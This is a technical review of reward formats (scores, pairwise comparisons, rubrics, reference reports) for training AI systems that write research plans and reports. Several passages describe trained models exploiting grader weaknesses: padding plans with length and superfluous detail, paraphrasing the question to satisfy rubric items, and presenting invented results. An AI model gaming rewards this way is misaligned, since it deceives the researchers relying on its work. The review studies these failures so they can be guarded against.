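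Adding a constant to all the outputs changes neither the Bradley–Terry loss nor the listwise loss. Gu and colleagues therefore added a regression term, with a weight of 0.1, to tie the outputs to the researcher's scale. The term uses the Huber loss, which grows more slowly than the squared error when the error is large, so one odd rating has less influence.

A rubric can supply a reward without a model trained on expert scores. A language model judges whether the report meets each criterion in the rubric, and the reward is the share of criteria met. Experts write or check the rubric.

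### What GRPO does with the rewards

In GRPO, the system writes several outputs for the same task. Each output's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and outputs with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero. The table shows four plans for the same experiment. Each plan's reward is the share of ten rubric items it meets.

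| Group of four plans | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Plans of different quality | 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| The same plans, harsher grader | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| All tied | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One plan meets one more item | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 |

A grader who is equally harsh on every output in a group does not distort the advantages. If experts grade the outputs directly, one expert should therefore grade the whole group. Otherwise a plan could get a high advantage just because it went to a lenient expert.

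When all the rewards in a group are tied, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to training, whether the plans are all excellent or all terrible. Such ties become common as scores approach the top of the scale. In the earlier five-level example, 96% of scores were at the top level once the reports had improved by three standard deviations. If eight reports get independent scores at that stage, all eight are tied in 72% of groups.

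Near-ties can do more damage than ties. In the last row of the table, dividing by a small standard deviation turns a difference of one rubric item into the largest advantage in the table. If the grader credited that item by mistake, training reinforces a response that didn't earn it. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division for a similar reason.

A reward model outputs continuous numbers, so its rewards are almost never exactly tied. But if the experts couldn't record differences among the best reports and gave them all the same score, the reward model has little basis for ordering those reports correctly. GRPO will still enlarge whatever small differences the reward model predicts.

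### A test on deep-research reports

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, came closest to a direct test of the formats. They trained a small language model to search the web and write long answers to open-ended questions. One question asked for the methodology of a study on poor sanitation in South African low-cost housing. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and a larger language model judged them with a rubric of five to seven items that a third model had written. The main difference between the training runs was how they turned these judgments into rewards:

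- **Overall score.** The judge read the whole rubric and gave each answer one score from 0 to 10.
- **Rubric scores.** The judge scored every item separately, and the reward was a weighted average.
- **Rubric scores with GDPO.** This method normalizes each part of the reward separately within the group before combining them, so an item with a narrow spread of scores still has an influence.
- **All pairs.** The judge compared all 28 pairs, and the reward was an answer's share of wins.
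- **Tournament.** The judge picked winners from small groups. Each winner got a point and went on to the next round, and the tournament ran up to eight times with new groups.

The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a benchmark of long research tasks. An epoch is one pass through the training questions. The last column shows the scores that an AI judge not used in training gave the first-epoch models.

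| Reward | After one epoch | After two epochs | After one epoch, new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 32.13 | 32.13 | 14.12 |
| Overall score | 38.60 | 32.14 | 30.45 |
| Rubric scores | 42.79 | 41.20 | 24.22 |
| Rubric scores with GDPO | 40.61 | 50.71 | 33.53 |
| All pairs | 46.25 | 50.57 | 35.50 |
| Best tournament | 52.28 | 55.09 | 43.06 |

With a single overall score, the model improved in the first epoch and lost the whole gain in the second. Comparisons did much better. But the last row exaggerates the advantage of tournaments, because it shows the best of several settings in each column. After two epochs, the ten tournament settings scored between 46.04 and 55.09, with an average of 51.8, and four scored below both GDPO and all pairs. The setting that led after one epoch fell from 52.28 to 47.81 after the second. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of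 these differences are probably due to chance.

The judge used the same rubric when it compared answers, so the study doesn't show that comparisons are better than rubrics. How the item scores were combined mattered about as much as the format. The same kind of item scores gave 41.20 with a plain weighted average and 50.71 with GDPO.

In the first two columns, the judge that supplied the rewards also did the final scoring, so a model could score well by learning that judge's preferences. The new judge still ranked the tournaments first, but it reversed the order of the overall score and the plain rubric scores. On a second benchmark, of medical questions, the formats were much closer together, with the scoring methods at 48.2 to 50.6, all pairs at 51.7 and the tournaments at 51.1 to 52.5. All the judges were AI models, so the study gives no direct evidence about what experts would prefer.

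### Reward models trained on researchers' ratings

Gu and colleagues collected 400 real research requests and had five language models propose an idea for each. Two PhD researchers rated all 2,000 ideas by how much they liked them, and three language models scored the ideas on qualities such as novelty and feasibility. Gu and colleagues then trained a separate reward model for each of the five raters on 320 of the requests. On the other 80, they measured how often each reward model ranked two ideas in the same order as its rater, counting only pairs that the rater had scored differently.

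| Whose ratings trained the reward model | Accuracy for the first researcher | Accuracy for the second researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other researcher | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

Each researcher's own reward model was the most accurate, but the other researcher's was nearly as good, so the two researchers seem to share most of their taste. Ratings from language models were a poor substitute, though part of the gap may be because the reward models trained on them were also given a literature review. The same 80 requests were also used to choose which version of each model to keep, so the accuracies in the first row are a little too high.

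The next step was to train a small language model with GRPO to write ideas for each researcher. In a blind test, the researchers compared its ideas with ideas from GPT-4.1, a larger model that was already old by 2026. The first researcher preferred the trained model's idea in 19 of 30 pairs, and the second in 17 of 30, for a total of 36 of 60. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in six. The researchers didn't compare the trained model with the same model before training, so the test doesn't measure how much the training helped.

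Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, had far more raters and far fewer ratings from each. They sent scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science five AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers. The 5,259 scientists who responded supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings, on scales from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility and the probability of being true. Correcting for each scientist's leniency would not have worked with only about five sets per person, so Bao and colleagues instead turned each scientist's ratings into pairs and trained on those.

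Bao and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry loss with an added margin based on how far apart the two ratings were. Five ranked hypotheses imply ten pairs, but they trained the model only on the four pairs of adjacent hypotheses. When they included the other six, the model was right on about 90% of the training pairs but fewer than 60% of new ones. The extra pairs contain no new judgments, and they seem to have made it easier for the model to memorize the existing ones.

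On new pairs, the biology model was right 69% of the time about novelty, 62% about feasibility and 67% about probability. Bao and colleagues compare this with reviewers at 46 conferences, who agreed 61% of the time on which of two papers was better. The comparison is loose, because those reviewers judged the overall quality of finished papers. The accuracies are also hard to compare with those Gu and colleagues reported, because their test included easy pairs with widely different ratings.

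Models trained only on novelty did worse than chance on feasibility, so a laboratory has to decide which quality it wants before it asks its experts. Asking for general enthusiasm would bring in other preferences, because the scientists were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, and probability affected their willingness more than twice as strongly as novelty. A system trained on that willingness might learn to propose safe, familiar work.

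The study also helps explain why a single score from an AI judge can be a weak reward. The AI judges' scores never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings. They bunched in the upper middle of the scale, which would give GRPO little variation to learn from, and telling the judges to use extreme scores barely widened the spread. When the judges compared two hypotheses directly, they were right about novelty 53% to 61% of the time, which was better than their scores had been. But their answers changed when Bao and colleagues put the question in a logically equivalent form.

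### Rubric rewards

Goel and colleagues trained a system with rubrics and used experts only to check the result. A language model extracted the research goals and their rubrics from published papers, including 6,872 in machine learning. The system wrote eight plans for each goal, and a frozen copy of the original model graded them with the rubric, which the system never saw. A plan got credit for a rubric item only if the relevant part also met seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws.

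Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared research plans from the trained model and the original model for 100 goals. Three of the experts evaluated each goal's plans for 45 minutes apiece, for a total of 225 hours. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan. This is the best evidence so far that training with a rubric-based reward can lead to research plans that experts prefer.

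The experts' more detailed answers were less favorable. They thought the trained model's plan was clearer to carry out in only 44% of comparisons and more feasible in only 36%. A rubric rewards a plan for covering more items, and adding up the item scores does nothing to discourage complexity. The grader was supposed to check for efficiency, and its efficiency scores improved during training. But a stronger model that Goel and colleagues used as a check found that efficiency got worse.

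Rubrics also encourage longer plans, which have more chances to satisfy an item and which AI judges tend to favor anyway. In early runs, the plans grew much longer, so Goel and colleagues set a 750-word limit and subtracted a full point from the reward of any plan that exceeded it. The system still learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses. After about 120 training steps, the grader's scores kept rising but the stronger model's scores no longer rose with them, and later plans contained superfluous details. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100.

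Another weakness is that some items only repeat the question. In Goel and colleagues' documentation example, the item about manual intervention repeats the goal, which already asks for a fully automated system. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) call this leakage in *PaperGym*, because a system can earn the reward by paraphrasing the task. They found that 11.9% to 34.1% of the criteria in earlier data sets could be inferred from the question alone. The figure is 3.7% in their own data set, which takes the question from a paper's goal and background and the reference answer from its methods and experiments. Some leaked items are still useful, because a plan that ignores a stated requirement is worse. But these are the first items that every plan will satisfy, and after that they can't separate one plan from another.

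Wang and colleagues also try to recover some of the detail lost in a total score. Before using the rubric as a reward, they show it to a copy of the model and train the original, which can't see the rubric, to match the copy's word-by-word predictions. This gives the original model guidance on every word rather than one score for the whole plan. Using both stages worked better than using either alone for models of three sizes, according to an AI grader.

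### Citations instead of experts

At 45 minutes each, 20,000 comparisons would take 15,000 hours. Goel and colleagues' experts also checked rubric items in those 45 minutes, so a comparison alone would be quicker. Still, collecting comparisons takes so long that many researchers look for existing labels instead.

Tong and colleagues trained their citation-based reward model, Scientific Judge, on 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period. The most accurate version picked the more cited paper in 83% of new pairs, and it did equally well on papers published after the training data. They then used a smaller version to train a system that proposes follow-up ideas, rewarding each idea according to its share of wins against the others in its group. In a majority vote of three language models, the trained system's ideas beat the original system's 81.5% of the time.

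Most of that gain didn't depend on citations. When Tong and colleagues used an ordinary language model as the judge during training, the system still won 73% of the time. They had no experts evaluate its ideas, and they acknowledge that nobody has carried any of the ideas out.

Scientific Judge did much worse in a test by other researchers. For *IDEAREWARD*, Xin, Xu and colleagues (2026) rewrote papers as research proposals with a question, motivation, method and experiment plan. Scientific Judge picked the proposal from the more cited paper in 60.6% of pairs and the one from the better-reviewed paper in 51.6%, barely more than chance. Tong and colleagues had reported 88.5% for pairs of ICLR papers with different review scores. The two tests used different papers, and Tong and colleagues showed the model abstracts, which usually mention results. These differences may explain part of the gap,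 which matters for a laboratory that wants to reward proposals before anyone has run the experiments.

In another of Xin and colleagues' tests, experts compared 50 human-written ideas with AI-written ones. Scientific Judge agreed with the experts on only 20% of the pairs. Several general-purpose reward models had a similar problem, which Xin and colleagues attribute to a bias towards AI-written text. Training on a reward with that bias could exaggerate a system's writing style without improving its research.

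Xin and colleagues trained their reward model, IdeaReward, on 19,670 pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The labels came from reviews, citations and artificial pairs, some of which included deliberately weakened ideas. The model's choices matched the labels on 67.8% of the review pairs and 72.4% of the citation pairs. When it chose the best of seven ideas on a topic, two experts preferred its choice to GPT-5.5's in 63% of the cases where they saw a difference, though this result could be due to chance. Mixing several kinds of label seems safer than relying on one, but all the automatic labels are still substitutes for an expert's opinion of the idea.

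Citations are an especially doubtful substitute in alignment research. A training method may attract citations because it makes models more useful, whether or not it makes them safer. A study that shows why a popular safety technique fails may be valuable because it leads people to stop working on the technique, but then fewer papers cite the study. Research on dangers that only future systems will pose may have few readers until those systems exist. Tong and colleagues concede that citations miss such delayed effects. Matching papers by field and date removes some differences in popularity, but not those between topics within alignment.

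### Choosing a format for training

The formats differ in what they cost the experts and in how the reward fails.

| Format | What experts' time yields | Main source of noise | As reports improve | Likely form of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | One number per report | Leniency and different use of the scale | Scores tie at the top | Fluent writing that makes a good overall impression |
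| Pairwise comparisons | One answer per two reports | Close pairs | Someone always wins, even if the difference is trivial | Looking better than the other report, for example by being longer |
| Ranked sets | Several comparisons per report | One misreading affects several comparisons | As for pairs | As for pairs |
| Rubric | A list that a model can apply to any number of reports on the same task | The grading model's mistakes | Every report meets every item | Length, extra detail and repeating the question |

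If each expert scores a small set of reports on the same task and breaks any ties, a laboratory can derive pairs or rankings from the scores and still know how good the experts thought each report was. Both studies with human ratings collected scores and then trained mainly on the order within each person's set. This is a sensible default, but neither study reports how well plain regression on the same ratings would have worked.

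Even if regression on raw scores gives a biased reward model, GRPO can remove some of the bias. Suppose a lenient expert read most of the reports on interpretability and a harsh one read most of those on oversight. The reward model will overvalue interpretability. If every task names its topic, all the outputs in a group get the same undeserved bonus, which cancels out. But if the task is to propose any alignment experiment, training will push the system towards interpretability.

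Comparisons still produce a reward after scores have reached their ceiling, but this is useful only while the judge can see real differences between reports. Once all eight reports in a tournament are equally good, some still earn points through luck or because the judge likes their style. The average share of wins stays at one half throughout training, so the laboratory needs a separate measure to see whether the reports are improving.

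No format prevents a model from gaming the reward. Gu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each idea in neutral wording before the reward model scored it, and took off points if another model found faults such as invented results. When they dropped the penalties for faults and kept the reward for taste, the ideas lost 69 of 76 comparisons with those of the full system. The judge was the same AI model whose taste the reward model had learned to imitate, so it rejected ideas that its own imitation had rewarded. Checks by AI models can also miss problems. Xin and colleagues gave four AI evaluators 50 ideas from papers that were already public, and the evaluators rated between 42% and 100% of them as novel. The laboratory therefore needs experts to judge some new outputs at regular intervals, and should stop training when their opinion of the outputs no longer improves as the reward rises.

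None of the studies discussed here trained a system on human experts' judgments of alignment research. Ye and Benton used alignment experiments, but with a language model in place of the human expert. None of these studies gave comparable experts the same number of hours with different formats and then trained a system on each set of judgments. Such an experiment would have to end with new experts comparing the systems' reports without knowing which system wrote each one. Detecting a 60% preference for one system over another takes about 200 independent comparisons, or 150 hours at the pace of Goel and colleagues' experts.

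## Deciding whether the best of a batch is good enough

Experts may prefer a system's latest reports to its earlier ones without thinking that any of them is worth publishing. To find out whether one is, a laboratory needs a quality bar, a fixed standard that a report must meet regardless of how good the others are.

### A worse batch with the same rewards

Suppose the rewards for the six reports in the earlier example are their true qualities, and the bar is 6. Reports A, C and E meet it. In a second batch, every report is three points worse, so the best has a quality of 4 and none meets the bar.

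| Report | Quality, first batch | Quality, second batch | Share of wins, both batches | GRPO advantage, both batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 4 | 100% | 1.36 |
| C | 6 | 3 | 70% | 0.62 |
| E | 6 | 3 | 70% | 0.62 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 40% | −0.12 |
| D | 4 | 1 | 20% | −0.87 |
| F | 3 | 0 | 0% | −1.61 |

The shares of wins and the advantages stay the same because both depend only on differences within the batch. Training reinforces A just as strongly in the second batch, where it is only the least bad.

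A bonus for meeting the bar helps only when some reports in a batch meet it and others don't. In the first batch, a 2-point bonus widens the gap between the advantages of C and B from 0.74 to 1.32. In the second batch, no report earns the bonus, so the advantages stay the same. They would also stay the same if all six reports passed, because the bonus would raise each score and the average by 2 points.

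A reward model trained on comparisons has the same limitation. The comparisons determine its rewards only up to a constant, and the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this constant can differ from one task to the next. If a plan for studying deception gets a reward of 3 and a plan for studying oversight gets a 1, the first plan isn't necessarily better, and both may be poor.

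### Ordering and placement

Scores can rank reports correctly and still be too high or too low, for example if every report gets at least a 7 when the bar is 6. Huang and Zhou separated errors in ranking from scores that are too high or too low in a study of AI reviewers. They had GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024, judge 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025 from their titles and abstracts. The sample had 30 papers at each score level from 2 to 8 and the few available at 1, 9 and 10. They treated the average human score as a paper's true quality and set the bar at 6.

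The model evaluated the papers by five methods, two of which used pairwise comparisons. Elo, a rating system from chess, moves points from the loser to the winner after each comparison, and moves more points if the result was unexpected. A Swiss tournament pairs papers with similar records so far.

| Method | Rank correlation with human scores | Average error in the scores | Scores between 6 and 8 |
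|---|---|---|---|
| Direct score for each paper | 0.422 | +2.13 | 97% |
| Elo, ten comparisons per paper | 0.410 | +0.67 | 37% |
| Scores for five papers at a time | 0.388 | +1.98 | 68% |
| Score after seeing three similar papers and their scores | 0.369 | +2.51 | 94% |
| Swiss tournament, eight rounds | 0.080 | +0.04 | 28% |

Direct scores and Elo ordered the papers about equally well, but direct scoring identified 4.3% of the papers that human reviewers had put below the bar, while Elo identified 66.4%. One paper got a 1 from all three of its human reviewers and a 7 from the model.

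Averaging five direct scores per paper raised the rank correlation from 0.396 to 0.482, but it hardly improved decisions about whether a paper cleared the bar. Averaging doesn't remove a general tendency to score too high.

Huang and Zhou then ran direct scoring, Elo and the Swiss tournament on all 11,513 scored submissions. Among the 8,655 that authors had not withdrawn, 59.5% were below the bar. For each method, they set the threshold so that the method rejected about that share. This raised the threshold for direct scores from 6 to 7.67.

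| | Direct scores | Elo |
|---|---|---|
| Below-bar papers caught, threshold of 6 | 0.5% | 61.4% |
| Below-bar papers caught, matched threshold | 66.9% | 62.7% |
| Agreement beyond chance (kappa), threshold of 6 | 0.004 | 0.076 |
| Agreement beyond chance (kappa), matched threshold | 0.112 | 0.079 |

With matched thresholds, direct scoring did slightly better than Elo with about a quarter as many model calls. Elo's earlier advantage therefore came from where its threshold was set, not from better ordering.

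Part of that placement came from how Huang and Zhou converted Elo ratings into scores. They stretched the ratings so that the lowest-rated paper got a 1 and the highest-rated got a 10. This suited a sample whose human scores ran from 1 to 10. In the second batch above, the same conversion would score A at 10, although its quality is 4.

The matched threshold helps diagnose what is wrong with a method, but the laboratory can't use it to decide whether a paper is good enough, because setting it requires already knowing what share of the papers are. If the laboratory reused the share from an earlier batch, it would reject 59.5% of the next one even if everything in it were excellent.

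None of the methods was good enough to make decisions alone. Rejecting every paper would have been right 59.5% of the time, compared with 57.7% for direct scores and 55.6% for Elo at their matched thresholds. A single human reviewer agreed with the average of the paper's other reviewers at a kappa of 0.341.

Which method worked best also depended on the model and the standard. With GPT-oss-120B, an open model, Elo overrated papers slightly more than direct scoring did, so comparisons don't guarantee good placement. When Huang and Zhou used citations to 126 of the papers as the standard, the best AI method was scoring five papers at a time, with a correlation of 0.380, compared with 0.568 for human scores.

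### The case for comparisons

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, favor pairwise comparisons for AI reviewers. They had GPT-4o mini compare random pairs from 7,158 ICLR 2024 submissions, ranked the papers with the Bradley–Terry model and selected as many as the conference had accepted. The selected papers averaged 20.0 citations, about the same as the papers ICLR accepted (19.4). Papers selected by the model's direct ratings averaged 11.4, and papers selected at random averaged 8.6.

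The two methods used very different numbers of judgments, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that direct scores order papers as well as comparisons do. Each direct rating combined three AI reviews, and most ratings were 6s or 7s, so many papers were tied. The comparison results improved steadily up to about 100,000 comparisons, or 28 per paper, and more slowly after that. When Huang and Zhou gave both methods the same number of calls, averaged direct scores ordered papers better than Elo. Neither study settles which method orders papers better in general, because Huang and Zhou used abstracts and human scores, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the papers' main text and citations.

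Zhang and colleagues also found biases that don't show up in citation averages. Their system accepted 12% of the papers on learning theory, while human reviewers accepted 50%. It tended to select papers on less novel topics, and 37.2% of its top selections came from ten institutions, compared with 26.7% of those chosen by human reviewers.

Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026) give another argument for comparisons in *From Isolated Scoring to Collaborative Ranking*. A score can mean different things at different conferences and in different years, so a model trained to predict scores may learn one conference's scoring habits. They trained a model to compare ICLR papers instead, and it also ranked papers well at five other conferences.

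Neither system sets a minimum standard of quality. Zheng and colleagues accept papers above a chosen rank, and Zhang and colleagues accept about 31% of submissions. Both systems would accept just as many papers if every submission had a fatal flaw.

### Allowing judges to reject every report

One way to learn about acceptability from comparisons is to add "none of these is good enough" as an answer. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, built this option into a reward model. The probability that a judge chooses report *i* is

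$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{1 + \sum_k e^{R_k}}$$

where $R_i$ is the report's reward. The 1 in the denominator stands for rejecting everything, which has a reward of 0. A report with a positive reward is therefore one that a judge would accept more often than not if it were the only choice.

Suppose two reports have rewards of 2 and 1. A judge chooses the better one 67% of the time, the other 24% and neither 9%. If the rewards are −1 and −2, the judge chooses the better one 24% of the time, the other 9% and neither 67%. Without the option to choose neither, the judge would choose the better report 73% of the time in both cases, and the comparison would not show that the second pair is worse.

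Rho and Lee tested the method on a film-review sentiment task. When they always took the response with the highest reward, unacceptable choices more than doubled as the number of candidates grew from 1 to 32. Also requiring the response to pass a calibrated threshold reduced these failures by 70%.

In a larger batch, errors are more likely to make at least one poor report look good. Suppose a laboratory has 100 reports of quality 4, and each gets one review with as much noise as those at NeurIPS 2014. On average, about four of the reports will score at least 6, and the chance that at least one does is 98%. The laboratory should therefore have new experts judge any report that seems to meet the bar.

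Adding a rejection option lets differences in leniency affect the results again, because a harsh expert will reject more pairs than a lenient one. Rho and Lee expect judges' standards to vary with the task as well. The option works best when the experts have first agreed on examples of acceptable reports.

### Comparing with a reference report

A laboratory can set a concrete minimum standard by choosing a published report that its experts agree is just good enough. It then asks judges to compare each new report with that one instead of with the others in the batch.

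In the next table, the reference report has a quality of 6. The chances come from the Bradley–Terry model, with one point of quality equal to one unit on the model's scale.

| Report | Chance of beating the reference, first batch | Chance of beating the reference, second batch |
|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 12% |
| C | 50% | 5% |
| E | 50% | 5% |
| B | 27% | 2% |
| D | 12% | 1% |
| F | 5% | 0.2% |
| Average | 36% | 4% |

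The average win rate against the reference drops from 36% to 4%, so the second batch is much worse. But comparisons with the reference are little help in ranking the reports within that batch. If judges compare each report with the reference once, there is a 78% chance that all six lose. Judges comparing A directly with C would prefer A 73% of the time.

*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem when ranking 22 language models on 750 tasks. The researchers used each model in turn as the reference and compared the resulting ranking with one based on all possible pairs. The strongest model, o3, was the worst reference, with a rank correlation of 0.818. It beat every other model on about 500 of the tasks, so those comparisons couldn't separate the others. Gemma 3 27B, a middling model, was the best reference,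 with a correlation of 0.957.

A reference that is good for ranking reports may therefore be above or below the bar, the minimum standard a report must meet. One reference can serve both purposes only when the system's reports are close to the bar. Otherwise, evaluators can use several references at different levels, as long as one of them is at the bar.

In *QUEST*, Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the web and write research reports. They settled on using a reference report after two other methods failed. First, a judge scored each report alone with a rubric, but about half the reports got nearly full marks. Next, the judge decided whether each report won, tied or lost against one from a stronger model. Almost every report lost, so nearly all the rewards were zero.

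In the version they kept, the judge reads both reports and scores them on the same rubric. The comparison score is

$$\frac{\text{new report's score}}{\text{new report's score} + \text{reference's score}}$$

A comparison score of 0.5 means the new report and the reference are equally good. Xie and colleagues give full reward at 0.5 or above, partial reward in three steps down to 0.425, and none below that. If the reference scores 0.80 on the rubric, a new report that scores 0.76 has a comparison score of 0.487 and gets a reward of 0.75. A report that scores 0.62 gets 0.25, and one that scores below about 0.59 gets no reward. This gives a weak system some credit for coming close. But every report at least as good as the reference gets the same reward, so the laboratory needs a better reference once most reports reach that level.

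In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared rewarding a language model's answers during training for beating one another with rewarding them for beating eight answers from a fixed model. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of everyday requests, the best run with fixed references scored 41.3%, and the corresponding run without them scored 40.0%. Training with fixed references also worked about as well or better on the other benchmarks. Wang and colleagues point out that if an answer's opponents come from the model being trained, the same answer can lose reward just because its opponents have improved.

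These results come from chat, general knowledge and mathematics, not research, and the quality of the fixed answers was unknown. A system that beats them all has improved, but it may still fall short of the laboratory's standard. Even with a well-chosen reference, a group of answers that usually loses to it can produce the same GRPO advantages as one that usually wins, so the laboratory has to track each group's average win rate separately or use it to decide which groups to train on.

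### Linking one round of judging to the next

The laboratory can also mix old reports into a new batch to correct for changes in experts' standards. If experts now score those reports half a point lower on average than before, the laboratory can add half a point to the new scores. Unlike a reference report, these linking reports don't need a known position relative to the bar.

The adjustment has its own error. Suppose each batch includes five reports from the previous batch, two experts score each of them in both rounds, and the noise is the same as at NeurIPS 2014. The estimated change in standards then has a standard error of 0.5 points. If each batch is linked only to the previous one, the errors accumulate, and after ten batches the standard error is 1.6 points, more than half the difference between the two batches in the example.

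Using the same five reports every time keeps the standard error at 0.5. But experts may recognize them and repeat their old scores, which would hide a real change in standards. A compromise is to keep a few permanent reports and replace the rest gradually, with different experts judging the permanent ones. The correction also assumes that experts have become equally strict about old and new reports, which may be wrong if the new ones use unfamiliar methods.

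### How reference reports fail

References that are too similar provide little information about the rest of the scale. This is Huang and Zhou's main explanation for why showing the model three papers and their scores didn't help. Most of the 100 reference papers they had chosen, on which all the reviewers agreed, scored near the middle of the scale, and none scored above 8. The average scores of the three papers shown had a standard deviation of only 0.93, compared with 2.16 for the papers being judged. The model's scores had almost no correlation with those of the references, so it wasn't simply copying them.

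Adding more references doesn't help if they are alike. Wang and colleagues found that 8 or 16 references gave most of the benefit, while 256 sometimes did slightly worse, and they suspect that many of the 256 were redundant. A laboratory should choose references that vary in both quality and type of research.

References also become outdated. A result that was worth publishing two years ago may be routine now, or later work may have refuted it. The reference may also have entered the system's training data, letting the system imitate it. And if the system trains against one reference for a long time, it may learn to exploit that reference's weaknesses.

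A human-written reference can also be too easy to beat if the judge has the bias towards AI-written text that Xin and colleagues found. Experts should regularly check the reference and some of the reports that the judge preferred to it. When the laboratory replaces a reference, experts should compare the old and new ones directly, so that the change doesn't accidentally raise or lower the standard.

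### Checking requirements before ranking

Some parts of a bar are easier to state than to illustrate with a reference report. The laboratory can write these parts as requirements, as in a rubric. Judges first check, for example, that the data are real and the code runs, and then rank the reports that pass.

Setting minimum requirements for each report prevents a well-written report with invented results from winning a comparison. It doesn't guarantee quality, because a trivial study can meet every requirement. If the requirements are too strict for an early system, every report fails and there are no passing reports to train on.

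*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a way to combine a pass/fail check with comparisons for AI agents that fix software. A program first checks whether each attempt passes. The model then compares passing attempts with each other and failing attempts with each other. These comparisons adjust the rewards, but a failed attempt can't receive a higher reward than a successful one. The adjustment also works when every attempt fails, and the laboratory can switch it off for failed attempts.

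GRPO makes that choice more important. Suppose four reports all fail, and ranking them gives rewards of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. GRPO turns these into advantages from −1.34 to 1.34, the same as if the rewards had been 0, 1, 2 and 3. So when a whole group fails, keeping the rewards small doesn't keep their effect on training small.

When every report in a batch fails, whether to rank them depends on why they failed. If the questions are good but the experiments are too small, reinforcing the best report should improve the system. If all the reports contain invented results, the top-ranked one may be the one whose inventions are hardest to detect, so the laboratory should leave the batch out of training.

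### Combining a bar with relative rewards

Relative rewards are most useful once a system is so good that scores no longer separate its reports. For this reason, *ArenaRL* (2026) replaces scores with tournament ranks. It also warns that comparing every output with a single reference can miss small differences between the outputs.

Ranks are always evenly spaced, so once the judge can no longer see real differences between reports, random ranks produce advantages as large as correct ones do. A bar gives the laboratory a reason to stop training then. If nearly all the reports meet the bar and experts can't reliably choose between them, further training on the same comparisons is of little use.

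A minimum standard matters most when someone has to act on a report. If a laboratory plans to rely on a study that says a model is safe to release, knowing that the study was the best of eight doesn't help. The experts should be free to conclude that none of the eight supports the decision. Rejecting a sound study means more work, but relying on a faulty one could lead to the release of a dangerous model.

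During training, a laboratory can first check whether each report meets the requirements, then compare the passing reports within each group to set their rewards. It can include reference reports to track overall quality. For publication or safety decisions, it should ask experts who took no part in the training whether the report is good enough.

Rankings can still help decide where those experts spend their time. Epstein and colleagues propose using an AI ranking to give extra human reviews to papers near a conference's acceptance threshold, while people make all the decisions. In their sample, 41% of the papers the ranking put in the borderline group belonged there, compared with 30% of papers chosen at random. They estimate that the proposal would improve only about 24 decisions at a conference with 30,000 submissions. A laboratory with a fixed bar would first have to find where that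 bar falls in the ranking, for example by including reference reports, because even the best report in the batch may fall below it.
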